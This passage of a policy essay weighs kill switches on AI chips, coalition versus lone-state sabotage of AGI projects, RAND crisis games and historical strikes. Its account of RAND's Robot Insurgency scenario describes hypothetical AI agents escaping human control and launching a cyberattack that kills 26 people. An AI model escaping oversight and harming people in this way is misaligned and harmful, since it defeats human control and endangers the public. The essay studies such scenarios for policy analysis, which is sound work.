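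With a switch that turns off AI chips, a state or coalition could largely avoid having to choose between secrecy and openness. Using the switch would kill nobody, everyone could see who had used it, and the chips' owner would have consented in advance. The difficulty is deciding how many governments must agree before the chips are turned off.

Suppose each of two governments independently has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wanting to use the switch without good reason. If either can act alone, the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 10 per cent. If both must agree, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent, but a cheating government can refuse to switch off its own project. A third country could break the tie, if the two rivals could find one that both trusted. Any such switch would also be an obvious target for hackers, and neither government is likely to accept one on chips that its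 armed forces depend on.

### What players did in RAND's crisis games

RAND has run games in which players act as senior American officials and advise the president during an AGI crisis. The games offer some evidence of how officials might reason, but not of what a coalition would do, because all the players represent the United States.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China's leaders have committed $200 billion to reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought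 the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even at some risk to stability between the two countries.

The players disagreed about the value of delay before they got to the method. This value, *D*, was the main point in dispute in the games, though the calculation takes it as given. Players wanted a government that could quickly judge whether AGI would give a lasting advantage.

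The other game is about attribution. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times for *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack turns vehicles, drones and infrastructure against the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when investigators trace the attack to AI agents that have escaped human control.

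Before players knew who was responsible, they wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible because a government can't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

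A saboteur that hides its role therefore risks provoking retaliation against the wrong country, and may also turn the victim against a state whose help both of them need. Smith and colleagues also found that players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned towards harsher responses. A victim that can't identify its attacker will usually have the same uncertainty, so covert sabotage may carry a higher escalation risk than the table shows.

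Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. Each run lasted two hours, and the players were responding to an attack rather than planning one. The nearest evidence on planning an attack is still the small sample of tabletop exercises in the MIRI critique of MAIM. Covert sabotage was common in those exercises, which fits the table's prediction for lone states.

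### When lone states announce and coalitions hide

Israel acted alone in 1981 and announced its strike the next day, even though the table favors sabotage for a lone state. Part of the reason is that few countries could have sent F-16s to Baghdad, so Israel was unlikely to stay anonymous. When *a* is close to 1, staying silent has almost no benefit, while claiming the strike adds some deterrence. Iraq was also busy fighting Iran, which probably lowered the risk of escalation. If the table's escalation cost for an open strike were 10 instead of 20, the lone state would score 8 by striking openly, twice its score for sabotage.

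Domestic politics may also have influenced the decision. Israel held an election three weeks after the raid, and the opposition accused Begin of timing the attack to win it. The calculation leaves out what a leader gains at home from a popular strike.

Israel also acted alone and used aircraft against Syria in 2007, but said nothing, so neither the number of attackers nor the weapon can explain the difference. Israel stayed silent this time because it expected a different response from Syria, which had something to hide.

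Coalitions have also used secrecy, sometimes to hide the coalition itself. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would invade Egypt and that the other two would then step in, supposedly to separate the armies. They used force openly, but the British and French justification depended on keeping the agreement secret, and suspicion spread within days. American pressure soon forced them to withdraw. A coalition brings legitimacy only if other states respect its members and believe its reasons, and the table's low legitimacy cost of 3 depends on both.

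A small partnership can also keep a secret for much longer than the leak arithmetic suggests. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. The partnership lasted until 1993. Suspicions reached the press in the 1990s, but the full story came out only in 2020. If each partner had a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, the two would have had about a 9 per cent chance of staying silent for those 23 years. But sabotage has to make something fail, which gives the victim a reason to investigate, whereas Crypto AG's machines appeared to work perfectly and gave most customers no such reason.
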